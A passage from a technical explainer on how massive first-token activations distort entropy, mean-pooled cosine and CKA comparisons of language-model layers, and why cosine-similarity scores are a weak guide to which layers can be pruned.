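$$\frac{M}{M + R} = \frac{4{,}000{,}000}{4{,}009{,}900} \approx 99.75\%$$

Centring doesn't help, because the mean of the 100 tokens is only about 20 along the spike's direction. Subtracting it leaves the first token at 1,980, and the share remains 99.75%.

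Researchers often summarise how a matrix's energy is spread with its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here, p_j is the share of the energy along the j-th singular direction. Entropy is low when a few directions hold nearly all of it. For the 100-token example, the theorem limits the entropy to about 0.04 bits, out of a possible 6.64. If we delete the first row, and the other 99 vectors point in unrelated directions, the entropy rises to about 6.6 bits even though those 99 vectors haven't changed.

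In many language models, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured it in six models, using 7,500 school maths problems. The entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's length grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 (standard deviation 0.18 across models). Llama-3-8B was an outlier because its first token is very long in almost all layers, so that length changes little between them.

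They then removed the spike from LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sink disappeared. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where the spike forms in stages, deleting one stage restored part of the entropy, and deleting all of them eliminated the entropy valley.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the entropy calculation includes the first token and, by the theorem, the entropy must be low once that token's vector is long enough. The ablation is better evidence that the spike causes the valley, but it also changes how the later layers process the text. A cleaner test would leave the model intact and recompute the entropy without the first token.

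Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the model uses massive activations to compress information. The theorem does not imply this, since one long vector can dominate the total while the other tokens keep all their differences. They also found that simple classifiers trained on the hidden states work best in the middle layers, and attribute this to compression. But we would equally expect classifiers to work well there if the low entropy came from one token and the other tokens were intact.

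*Layer by Layer* (2025) defines two versions of this entropy. Prompt entropy uses the tokens of one text, so a first-token spike can dominate it directly. Dataset entropy uses the average of each text's tokens, which the spike can also distort.

### Averaging over tokens can turn the spike into a measure of length

Many studies compare texts by averaging all their tokens into one vector, a step called mean pooling. If only the first token has a spike of length 2,000, the average over T tokens contains an offset of length 2,000/T, and its direction is the same for every text. Suppose the other tokens contribute an average vector of length 5, at right angles to the spike and unrelated between texts. Two texts of equal length then have these cosines:

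| Tokens per text | Offset from the first token | Cosine of two unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

Averaging over all tokens can make short texts look nearly identical, whatever they are about. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared pairs of words this way and found a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, including random ones, because a single early token dominated the result. The study then left out the first position.

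The problem is worse when the texts differ in length. With the same numbers, a 10-token text and a 20-token text with identical content are 100 apart, while two 10-token texts with unrelated content are only about 7 apart. A nearest-neighbour search by Euclidean distance would therefore group short texts mostly by length. Cosine similarity is instead biased towards the shortest texts. A 100-token text has a cosine of 0.94 with an unrelated text of the same length, but 0.97 with an unrelated 10-token text.

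This can make layers look more similar or more different than they are. A text's length is the same at every layer, so two middle layers can share most of their nearest neighbours because both arrange the texts by length. The neighbours can also change completely between a middle layer and a layer before the spike appears or after a late block cancels it, even if the content of the other tokens has not changed. CKA compares dot products between these pooled vectors, so it has the same problem.

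Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens makes the offset from the first token almost constant, and subtracting the mean vector then removes most of it. This works less well in models such as LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop can add a second spike, so texts with and without a full stop would have different offsets.

Massive activations are one reason pooled vectors can depend on text length. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) attributes the dependence to another, anisotropy. Suppose every token has a component of magnitude 5 in a direction common to all texts, plus an unrelated component of magnitude 8.7. Averaging keeps the common component and shrinks the rest, so the expected cosine between two unrelated texts is 0.77 at 10 tokens and 0.97 at 100. Anisotropy thus makes longer texts look more alike, whereas a first-token spike makes them look less alike.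 Leaving out the first token could therefore reverse the effect of length rather than eliminate it.

The comparison with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, supports the role of anisotropy. The paper kept an image fixed and varied the length of 400 texts. With mean pooling, text length explained less than 1% of the variation in cosine. The paper attributes this small effect to CLIP's training, which makes its vectors less anisotropic.

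### Leaving out the first token

The simplest remedy is to run the model on the full text but omit the first token from the comparison. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does this for Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2, averaging only over the tokens of the text itself. Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 automatically begin every text with a special start token. GPT-2 does not, so the paper puts an end-of-text marker in front. Omitting the first position therefore never discards a real word.

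Deleting the start token from the model's input, by contrast, often doesn't work. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that in LLaMA models, removing it affected the attention sink only in the first two layers. In later layers, the token now in first position attracted attention almost as strongly. In Mistral, though, the sink largely disappeared. A script that filters out start tokens by name would therefore miss the problem in a LLaMA model run without one.

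Omitting one position may also not be enough. Massive activations occur at punctuation marks and common words in LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral, and they can also occur at later tokens in models that process other kinds of input. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found attention sinks at positions 0, 20 and 21 in one example, with hidden states that pointed in nearly the same direction. Rotating an ordinary token's hidden state towards that of the start token created a new sink and new massive activations at that position.

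Looking for spike tokens is therefore safer than assuming where they are. McClendon and colleagues identify the spike token as the position with the largest activations, because it was not always the first position in their models. They also warn that the usual threshold of 100 misses the same pattern in smaller models, where all values are lower. A comparison across depth should omit the same tokens at every layer. If a token is omitted only at the layers where it spikes, the two layers are no longer compared on the same inputs.

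Another option is to divide each token's vector by its length before building the matrix or taking the average. In the 100-token example, this reduces the first token's share of the energy from 99.75% to 1%. The result is also closer to what later blocks receive, since RMSNorm removes differences in length too. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, RMSNorm limits any single coordinate to 64 before its learned scaling, however large the raw value. But dividing by length discards real differences in length between ordinary tokens, and it leaves the spike tokens all pointing in the same direction.

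### Does the model need its massive activations?

The main objection to leaving out massive activations is that the model may depend on them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B, at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced the values with their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. Accuracy therefore depended on the values being present, but hardly at all on whether they varied with the text.

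*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models and found that not all of them break. The table gives some of the results as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to guessing among five equally likely tokens.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
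|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

The paper found no reliable way to predict which models would break. One model it tested, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations.

Researchers have proposed several functions for massive activations. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that they make predictions less sensitive to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input. Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT model reduced the share of predictions that survived such changes from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random activations reduced it only to 57%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs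 also fell, from 63% to 26%, so zeroing the largest activations damaged the model in general, not just its robustness.

A trained model can depend on massive activations even if transformers in general do not need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and added a second normalisation step at the output of each block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Other changes to the normalisation reduced the largest activation to 92 or 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. All of these models still had attention sinks, so sinks don't require massive activations either.

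Vemula (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, using models with 160 and 290 million parameters. Vemula split the residual stream in two, one for intermediate work and a protected one for the final prediction. If massive activations were only a side effect of using one stream for both purposes, the protected stream should not have developed them, but it still developed an outlier concentrated on the first token.

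That outlier was much weaker than in a standard model. In the 290-million-parameter version, the largest coordinate was on average 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard model. A third model, with normalised queries and keys, had a ratio of 6.8 and no concentration on the first token, yet reached about the same perplexity. These results suggest that training easily produces the outlier, but they are weak evidence that a model needs it.

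Whether to include the spike in a comparison depends mainly on what the score is for. Replacing the massive values with constants barely affects the model's performance, so a study of how layers represent different texts should lose very little information about the text by leaving them out. The spike has to be included when the score is used to choose which layers to delete. In LLaMA2-7B, deleting the second layer would remove the block that creates the spike, and an average over the remaining tokens would not show this.

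## Does high cosine similarity between neighbouring layers mean that a layer does little?

In most layers of a large language model, a token's hidden state points in almost the same direction after the layer as before it. Pruning methods often use this high cosine similarity as a sign that the layer does little and can be removed. Rogue dimensions and massive activations can inflate the similarity, but it would be high even without them, because each layer adds its output to a hidden state that already has a large norm.

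### Adding to a long vector hardly turns it

Suppose a layer's output is at right angles to the residual stream and ρ times as long. If the old vector has length 1, the new one has length √(1 + ρ²), and their dot product is 1. The cosine between them is therefore

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

| Output length relative to the stream (ρ) | Cosine | Turn in degrees |
|---|---|---|
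| 0.1 | 0.995 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 26.6 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45 |

If a layer adds an output that is orthogonal to the residual stream and 30% as long, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is still 0.96. For small orthogonal outputs, 1 minus the cosine is about ρ²/2, where ρ is the output's length divided by the stream's, so halving the output's length reduces this value to about a quarter.

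The stream also grows with depth, which makes the same output count for less. Suppose the token's original vector has length 1 and every layer adds an independent vector of length 1. These vectors are nearly at right angles, so the stream entering layer l has a length of about √l. The cosine between that layer's input and output is then

$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{l}{l+1}}$$

| Layer | Cosine | 1 minus cosine |
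|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.016 |

A plot of these cosines rises steeply and then flattens, as if the representations had stabilised by about layer 10. Layer 30 scores 18 times lower than layer 1, although both add the same amount. If the model has 32 layers, its final vector is the sum of 33 terms of equal length. Removing any one term while keeping the rest unchanged gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 0.985.

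Real layers don't add equal and independent vectors, so this is only a baseline. But it means a cosine of 0.98 at layer 30 is no evidence that the layer is unusual.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive essentially the same curve for a randomly initialised transformer but draw the opposite conclusion, that deep layers may play a relatively small role. Their derivation assumes that layer outputs are the same size at every depth, so the cosine rises only because the residual stream's norm grows. The derivation therefore can't show that deep layers contribute less to the final sum. The argument also fails at the last layer, as they acknowledge. Removing that layer from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its MLP block raised it to 12.35, and removing only its attention block raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP block works as part of the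 model's output stage.

### Pruning scores built on cosine

The usual pruning score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. Men and colleagues call this score Block Influence and delete the layers where it is lowest.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, compare hidden states n layers apart and convert the cosine into an angular distance:

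$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\big(\cos(h_l, h_{l+n})\big)$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors. The method uses only the last token of each text, because only that token can attend to all the others. It then deletes the block of n consecutive layers with the smallest distance. A small amount of fine-tuning can be used afterwards to "heal" the model.

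With equal updates, a block of eight layers has an angular distance of 0.30 if it starts at layer 4 and 0.17 if it starts at layer 24. The method would therefore always select the deepest block available. In real models, Gromov and colleagues found the smallest distances mostly among the deeper layers, except for blocks that included the last layer.

If we delete a block, the next layer receives the block's input in place of its output. If the two are nearly the same, that layer and the ones after it should compute nearly the same thing as before. This argument for these scores doesn't depend on a layer contributing little to the final sum. Gromov and colleagues add that an error introduced early passes through more layers, which is a separate reason to expect deep layers to be safer to remove.

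Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, turn part of this reasoning into a theorem. Take the best possible prediction of some target, such as the right answer to a question, from each of two neighbouring layers. Suppose that hidden states have length 1, that the average of 1 minus their cosine is below ε/2, and that the best prediction from both layers together changes by at most α or β times the change in either hidden state. The expected squared difference between the two separate predictions is then less than

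$$2(\alpha^2 + \beta^2)\,\varepsilon$$

For an average cosine of 0.98, ε is about 0.04. The limit is then 0.16 if α and β are both 1, and 16 if they are both 10. A limit of 16 is uninformative for a target coded as 0 or 1, because the squared difference can't exceed 1 anyway. The theorem therefore supports using cosine only where predictions aren't very sensitive to small changes in the hidden state.

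Hartman and colleagues warn that a small change in representation does not guarantee a small change in performance. For example, they let image tokens skip the first four layers of models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, those tokens had an average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) of 0.025 at layer 4, and accuracy on general questions fell only from 56.4% to 55.3%. In Qwen 2.5 VL, the distance was similar, at 0.032, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 58.7%.

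### How well does cosine-based pruning work?

Men and colleagues used Block Influence to remove about a quarter of the parameters of four models. Without retraining, the models kept 85 to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks, more than with any of the three rival methods. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) introduces a different measure of how much each layer contributes to the accumulated stream, but finds that Block Influence ranks layers better for pruning.

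The effect of removing layers varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. After Men and colleagues removed nine of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. Its score on XSum, a summary-writing test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but left the MMLU score unchanged.

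Gromov and colleagues found a similar split. In Llama 2 70B, they could remove roughly 40% of the layers before MMLU accuracy collapsed, but scores on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) fell as soon as they removed any. They also tried deleting the deepest layers, apart from the last, without computing any similarity. After healing, this worked about as well as choosing layers by angular distance, but without healing it did much worse. The score therefore carries some information about which layers one can remove from an otherwise unchanged model.

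Removing layers can harm newer models far more. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used Block Influence to choose seven layers to remove from each of several models. The perplexities below are averages over three datasets. The mean cosine is over all pairs of layers and is calculated from a score in the paper.

| Model | Layers | Mean cosine between layers | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
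|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 | 0.52 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.45 | 8.5 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.62 | 13.7 | 262.7 |

Qwen3-8B had the most similar layers on average and was damaged the most, even though it lost a smaller share of its layers. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but high average similarity clearly didn't make this model's layers safe to remove. Yun and colleagues' own method also uses cosine similarity, but it groups similar layers and spreads the deletions across the groups. It reached a perplexity of 27.9 on Qwen3-8B. They accept that layers with similar hidden states may perform different functions, and use similarity only as a pruning signal.

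### A tiny change that decides the answer

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that removing the layer with the lowest score can reduce a transformer's accuracy from perfect to zero. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer for which this happens and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of ε.

A simplified version of their construction needs only three coordinates. The model answers "class 0", the correct answer, if the first coordinate of its final vector is larger than the second, and "class 1" if it is smaller. With numbers chosen for illustration, the computation goes like this:

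| Step | Hidden state | Cosine with previous state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.99995 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and removes the 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.01 |

Layer 2 hardly turns the vector. But if we remove it, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, the final vector is (0, 1, 0), and the model gives the wrong answer.

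The construction requires later layers to amplify a small change, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also requires some coordinates to be irrelevant to the answer, so that other layers can change them a lot and get high scores without being useful. In the example, layers 1 and 3 have low cosines mainly because of the third coordinate, which has no effect on the answer.

This doesn't contradict Hartman and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible prediction from a layer. In the general version of the construction, the original token vector already contains the correct label, but in coordinates that the output stage doesn't use to predict it. An ideal classifier could read the label before or after layer 2, but the model can't use it until after layer 2, because the later layers have fixed weights that only work if the label is in particular coordinates.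 A layer can therefore be indispensable even if it adds no new information.

The proof sets the weights by hand, so it can't tell us how often trained models behave this way.

### What happens when researchers remove the layers

To find out, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from three trained models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured how accuracy changed on ten datasets:

- general text and instructions: C4 and LIMA
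- code and maths: CodeAlpaca and MathInstruct
- reading comprehension and science questions: BoolQ, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge
- common sense: HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande

The analysis leaves out the first two and last two layers, which are obviously important and behave as outliers. If the cosine score worked perfectly, layers with higher scores would cause larger losses in accuracy, so the correlation between score and change in accuracy would be close to −1.

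| Model | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

Including the outermost layers would probably have strengthened the correlations, but a pruning method has to choose among the middle layers, where the score explains little.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case of the cosine score failing to identify an important layer. Its score is very low, which would rank it among the least relevant layers, but removing it cut accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets and reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge to chance.

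Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, and that they considered the error substantial in 53.6% of all cases. The second figure is more useful because the first counts even a layer ranked 12th instead of 11th as an error. With 28 layers to rank, random guessing would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Many layers also have nearly equal effects on accuracy, so their true order is uncertain.

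The mismatch arises partly because a layer's importance depends on the task, while its cosine score is nearly the same on every dataset. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct but by about 1% on CodeAlpaca. Removing layer 23 of Mistral increased accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct but reduced it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca, so no single ranking of layers could be right for both tasks.

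### Choosing layers by accuracy instead

Hinostroza and colleagues propose scoring each layer by the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that is lost when they remove it. They used this score to prune 25% of LLaMA-3-8B, repeatedly deleting the least relevant part and recomputing all the scores. They ran the other methods the same way, with no healing. The figures are average accuracies on eight benchmarks.

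| How the method ranks layers | Separate pruning for each task | One pruned model for all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy after removal | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Cosine similarity | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| Perplexity after removal | 54.9% | 47.1% |
| Gradient-based estimate of the loss | 52.4% | 56.1% |

Accuracy wins clearly, but it had the advantage of being measured on training data from the same benchmarks that supplied the test questions, in the same format. When Hinostroza and colleagues computed the accuracy score on C4's general web text instead, the pruned model averaged only 50.2%, about ten points below the one pruned by cosine similarity. Perplexity, which also directly tests the effect of removing each layer, did worse than cosine similarity too. To be better than a similarity score, a removal test has to measure performance on something close to the intended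 use.

Cosine similarity is also much faster to compute. One pass over the sample texts gives a score for every layer, whereas the accuracy method needs a separate pass for each layer it removes. Averaged over four datasets, pruning LLaMA-3-8B took under 9 minutes with cosine similarity and 4.6 hours with accuracy.

Fine-tuning after layers are removed, known as healing, narrows the gap between the methods. With 25% of the layers removed, the healed models performed nearly the same whichever method had chosen the layers, and even a random choice was competitive. With 50% removed, the accuracy method kept 42.2% of above-chance performance, cosine 31.2% and random deletion 20.5%, so cosine was still useful for choosing layers. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test data to pick the best stage of fine-tuning, so all three figures are probably somewhat too high.

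The choice of score also changes what researchers conclude about the model. Gromov and colleagues had suggested that reasoning needs the deeper layers, because GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as they pruned. When Hinostroza and colleagues used accuracy to choose which layers to prune from LLaMA-3-8B, the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, and lost little on GSM8K after two deletions. Some of the immediate drop that Gromov and colleagues saw evidently came from removing the wrong layers. Some of the difference comes from recomputing the scores after each deletion, which made the HellaSwag drop less abrupt even with cosine similarity.

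### Removal tests only one kind of importance

Accuracy after removing a layer is a better guide than cosine similarity to the effect of the removal, but it doesn't measure how much the layer does. Two layers might do the same job, so that the model stays accurate without either one but not without both. Removing them one at a time would make both look irrelevant.

Hinostroza and colleagues found such dependence between layers in Mistral. On MathInstruct, layer 17 was moderately relevant at first and became highly relevant after they removed later layers. Layer 31 became less relevant after they removed layer 23, perhaps because it had been correcting that layer's errors. When they used the original accuracy scores to delete eight layers at once, the model's accuracy was 0.22. Recomputing the scores after each deletion led them to choose a different set, and accuracy was 0.44.

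Removing a layer can also exaggerate its importance. The later layers were trained with that layer's output, so some of the damage comes from giving them an unfamiliar input. Fine-tuning after removal (healing) repairs much of the damage at low pruning ratios, which is consistent with this explanation, although fine-tuning could also train the remaining layers to compute what the removed ones did.

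### What cosine misses by ignoring length

Part of the unfamiliarity is a change in vector length, which cosine similarity ignores. *FinerCut* (2024) gives this as a reason to consider Euclidean distance when comparing a pruned model's output with the original.

The stream's length matters even though each block receives a normalised vector, because the block adds its output to the unnormalised stream. Suppose a layer doubles the stream's length from 10 to 20 without changing its direction, so the cosine similarity is 1. If the next layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream, it turns the stream by 14 degrees. Without the first layer, the next layer receives the same normalised input and adds the same vector, but this turns the stream by 27 degrees. Every later layer similarly has too much influence on the stream's direction until the lengths match again.

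*Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that every layer of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the size of the hidden states. The largest increase, in an early layer, exceeds 70%. To compensate for a deleted layer, they estimate the ratio of its output size to its input size, averaged over coordinates, and multiply the hidden states by that ratio. They build this scaling into the weights of the earlier layers, so it adds no computation when the pruned model runs.

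They tested this on LLaMA-3-8B after removing seven of its 32 layers by Block Influence. The perplexities are averages over three datasets.

| Version of the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unpruned | 8.5 |
| Seven layers removed at once | 58.4 |
| Removed at once, with length restored | 37.4 |
| Removed one at a time, with scores recomputed | 38.4 |
| Removed one at a time, with length restored after each | 27.2 |

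Restoring the length, without retraining or replacing the missing layers, undid about two-fifths of the increase in perplexity. The remaining damage must involve changes of direction, which a single multiplier can't correct. When Chen and colleagues instead removed a block of seven consecutive layers, chosen by the cosine similarity between the block's input and output, perplexity reached 2,839, and their full method reduced it only to 231. The two pruning rules gave results almost 50 times apart on the same model, although both rely on cosine similarity.

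In *PCC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also criticise cosine distance for ignoring length, but correct individual coordinates instead. They found that about 0.5% of coordinates change far more between layers than the rest, and fitted a multiplier and an offset to each of these where layers were missing. Across four models, this improved perplexity by an average of 40.99% when the missing layers were consecutive, but by only 3.58% when they were scattered.

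Their comparison of earlier methods also shows how strongly the choice of score affects which layers are removed. In LLaMA2-7B, a method that uses cosine removed layers 23 to 29, while one that uses perplexity removed layers 10, 11, 14, 15, 23, 24 and 27. The cosine method could remove only consecutive layers, but these did not have to be late ones. The equal-update calculation predicts a preference for late layers.

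### Layers still labelled "idle"

Despite these results, researchers still use high cosine similarity as evidence that layers do little. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divided models into early layers that interpret the input, middle layers that reason and final layers that produce text. They split the reasoning layers into "active" and "idle" ones, and classified consecutive layers as idle if the cosine similarity between neighbours exceeded 0.94. They chose this threshold because the similarity levelled off at about 0.95 in the late reasoning layers.

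The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output can be 0.94 even when the layer adds a vector at right angles to its input and 36% as long. If every layer added an independent vector of the same length, the similarity would exceed 0.94 from layer 8 onwards, so a 0.94 threshold would classify all those layers as idle even though they add as much as the earlier ones.

Shao and colleagues tested their division by quantising one group of layers at a time, which stores the group's weights with fewer bits and so less precisely. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, quantising the idle group did less harm than quantising the active group on all four tasks. On a logical deduction task, accuracy was 48.9% with the idle layers quantised, 43.2% with the active layers quantised, and 48.6% with the final, text-producing layers quantised, although those final layers are supposed to be essential. The test doesn't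 separate layers that do nothing from layers that tolerate imprecise weights. Quantising the active group also affected far more weights, because for this task it contained 20 of the model's 32 layers.

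## What does CKA measure, and when does it mislead?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each layer's mean before comparing how the layers arrange a set of inputs, so an offset shared by all the inputs can't inflate the score. But it weights high-variance directions far more heavily than others, so one direction, or even one token with a very large norm, can determine the score.

### Computing CKA step by step

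Take the representation matrices X and Y of two layers for the same n inputs, with one row per input. The layers may have different numbers of coordinates. Linear CKA, the usual version, takes three steps:

1. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.
2. Multiply each matrix by its transpose to get the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of inputs i and j at that layer.
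3. Read each Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and take the cosine between the two lists.

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of English and French questions and statements, one layer encoded the language as 1 or −1 and the next encoded the sentence type in the same way. The dot product of two inputs is therefore 1 at the first layer if they share a language and −1 otherwise, and 1 at the next layer if they share a type and −1 otherwise. The two tables of dot products agree in 8 of their 16 entries and differ in sign in the other 8, so the products of matching entries sum to 0 and CKA is 0.

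Suppose the next layer keeps the language coordinate and adds a second coordinate for the sentence type, s times as large. Its CKA with the first layer is then 1/√(1 + s⁴). The language information is intact for any s, but CKA is 0.99 if the new coordinate is a third as large as the old one, 0.71 if they are equally large and 0.11 if the new one is three times as large.

Kernel CKA replaces the dot product in step 2 with another measure of how alike two inputs are. The most common choice is the RBF kernel:

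$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The RBF kernel is close to 1 for two inputs much closer together than σ and close to 0 for two inputs much further apart. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They got similar results from the RBF and linear kernels in most experiments, and most later studies use the linear kernel.

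### Why CKA ignores rotation but not stretching

CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but not uneven stretching. Part of the case for this choice is a theorem by Kornblith and colleagues, which shows that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map can't distinguish between representations with at least as many coordinates as inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. For example, with 1,000 texts and 4,096 coordinates, some invertible linear map will turn any such representation into any other.

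Rotation is safer to ignore because it preserves every distance and dot product between inputs. Scaling has to be uniform because a measure that ignored rotations, reflections and separate rescaling of each coordinate would ignore all invertible linear maps, and the theorem would apply to it. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each coordinate, then another rotation or reflection.

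They also tested the measures by training ten copies of a small image network from different random starting points and matching each layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for SVCCA. On small transformers, though, every measure did better than chance, and RBF CKA and one form of canonical correlation were only slightly ahead of the rest. CKA's large advantage on the image network is therefore weak evidence that it is the best measure for transformers.

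### Directions with more variance dominate the score

A formula in the same paper shows what CKA weights most heavily:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance along a layer's i-th principal component, and uᵢ is the vector of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. CKA therefore compares every component of one layer with every component of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the two components' variances.

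If one component holds nearly all the variance at both layers, all the other terms become negligible:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) \approx \langle u_X^1, u_Y^1 \rangle^2$$

The score is then the squared cosine between two lists of n numbers, however many thousand coordinates the layers have.

A component can dominate CKA while accounting for much less than all the variance, because CKA weights a component that both layers share by the square of its variance. This can happen, for example, when two layers have the same first component and each also has 100 smaller components of equal size that are unrelated to the other layer's.

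| Variance in the shared component | CKA |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.86 |
| 9% | 0.49 |

The last row is realistic for language models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance of 2,048 token vectors in each of several models. On average, the largest single coordinate held about 9% of the total variance (1 to 17% across models), and the top five held about 19%. The paper calls this concentration moderate. The first principal component always holds at least as much variance as the largest coordinate, so even a moderate concentration could account for half of a CKA score if the other components are small. These low figures also suggest that the sample contained few or no massive activations, since a handful would have taken up most of the variance.

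*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gradually adjusts synthetic data to increase its similarity score with a reference dataset, and tracks which of the reference's components the synthetic data captures. The synthetic data captured the second component only at a much higher score under CKA than under angular Procrustes similarity, which rotates one representation to best fit the other and measures the fit. For a reference with 90% of its variance in one component and 10% in a second, data that reproduces only the first component has a CKA of 0.994, while the cosine that angular Procrustes is based on is 0.949.

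### One long token can fix the score near 1

CKA is most vulnerable when the rows of the matrix are the tokens of one text. Take the earlier text of 100 tokens, whose first token has length 2,000 while the other 99 have length 10. Suppose that the first token is at right angles to the rest at both layers. After centring, it produces a component with a variance of 3,960,000, while the other 99 tokens have at most 9,900 between them. CKA is lowest if those 99 tokens vary along a single direction at each layer and the two resulting components are unrelated. Even then, it is about

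$$\frac{3{,}960{,}000^2}{3{,}960{,}000^2 + 9{,}900^2} \approx 0.999994$$

The layers are similar only in that the first token is far from all the others. Moving the massive values to different coordinates in the second layer wouldn't lower the score, because CKA ignores rotation.

This can happen even when the first token is less than 200 times longer. The table assumes that the other 99 tokens vary equally along ten directions at each layer, again with no relation between the layers.

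| First token's length relative to the others | CKA |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.07 |
| 5 times | 0.38 |
| 10 times | 0.91 |
| 20 times | 0.99 |

CKA can also fall close to zero when only one token's vector changes. Suppose 100 token vectors each have length 10 and vary equally along ten directions. If the next layer stretches the first vector to length 2,000 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, CKA between the two layers is about 0.03.

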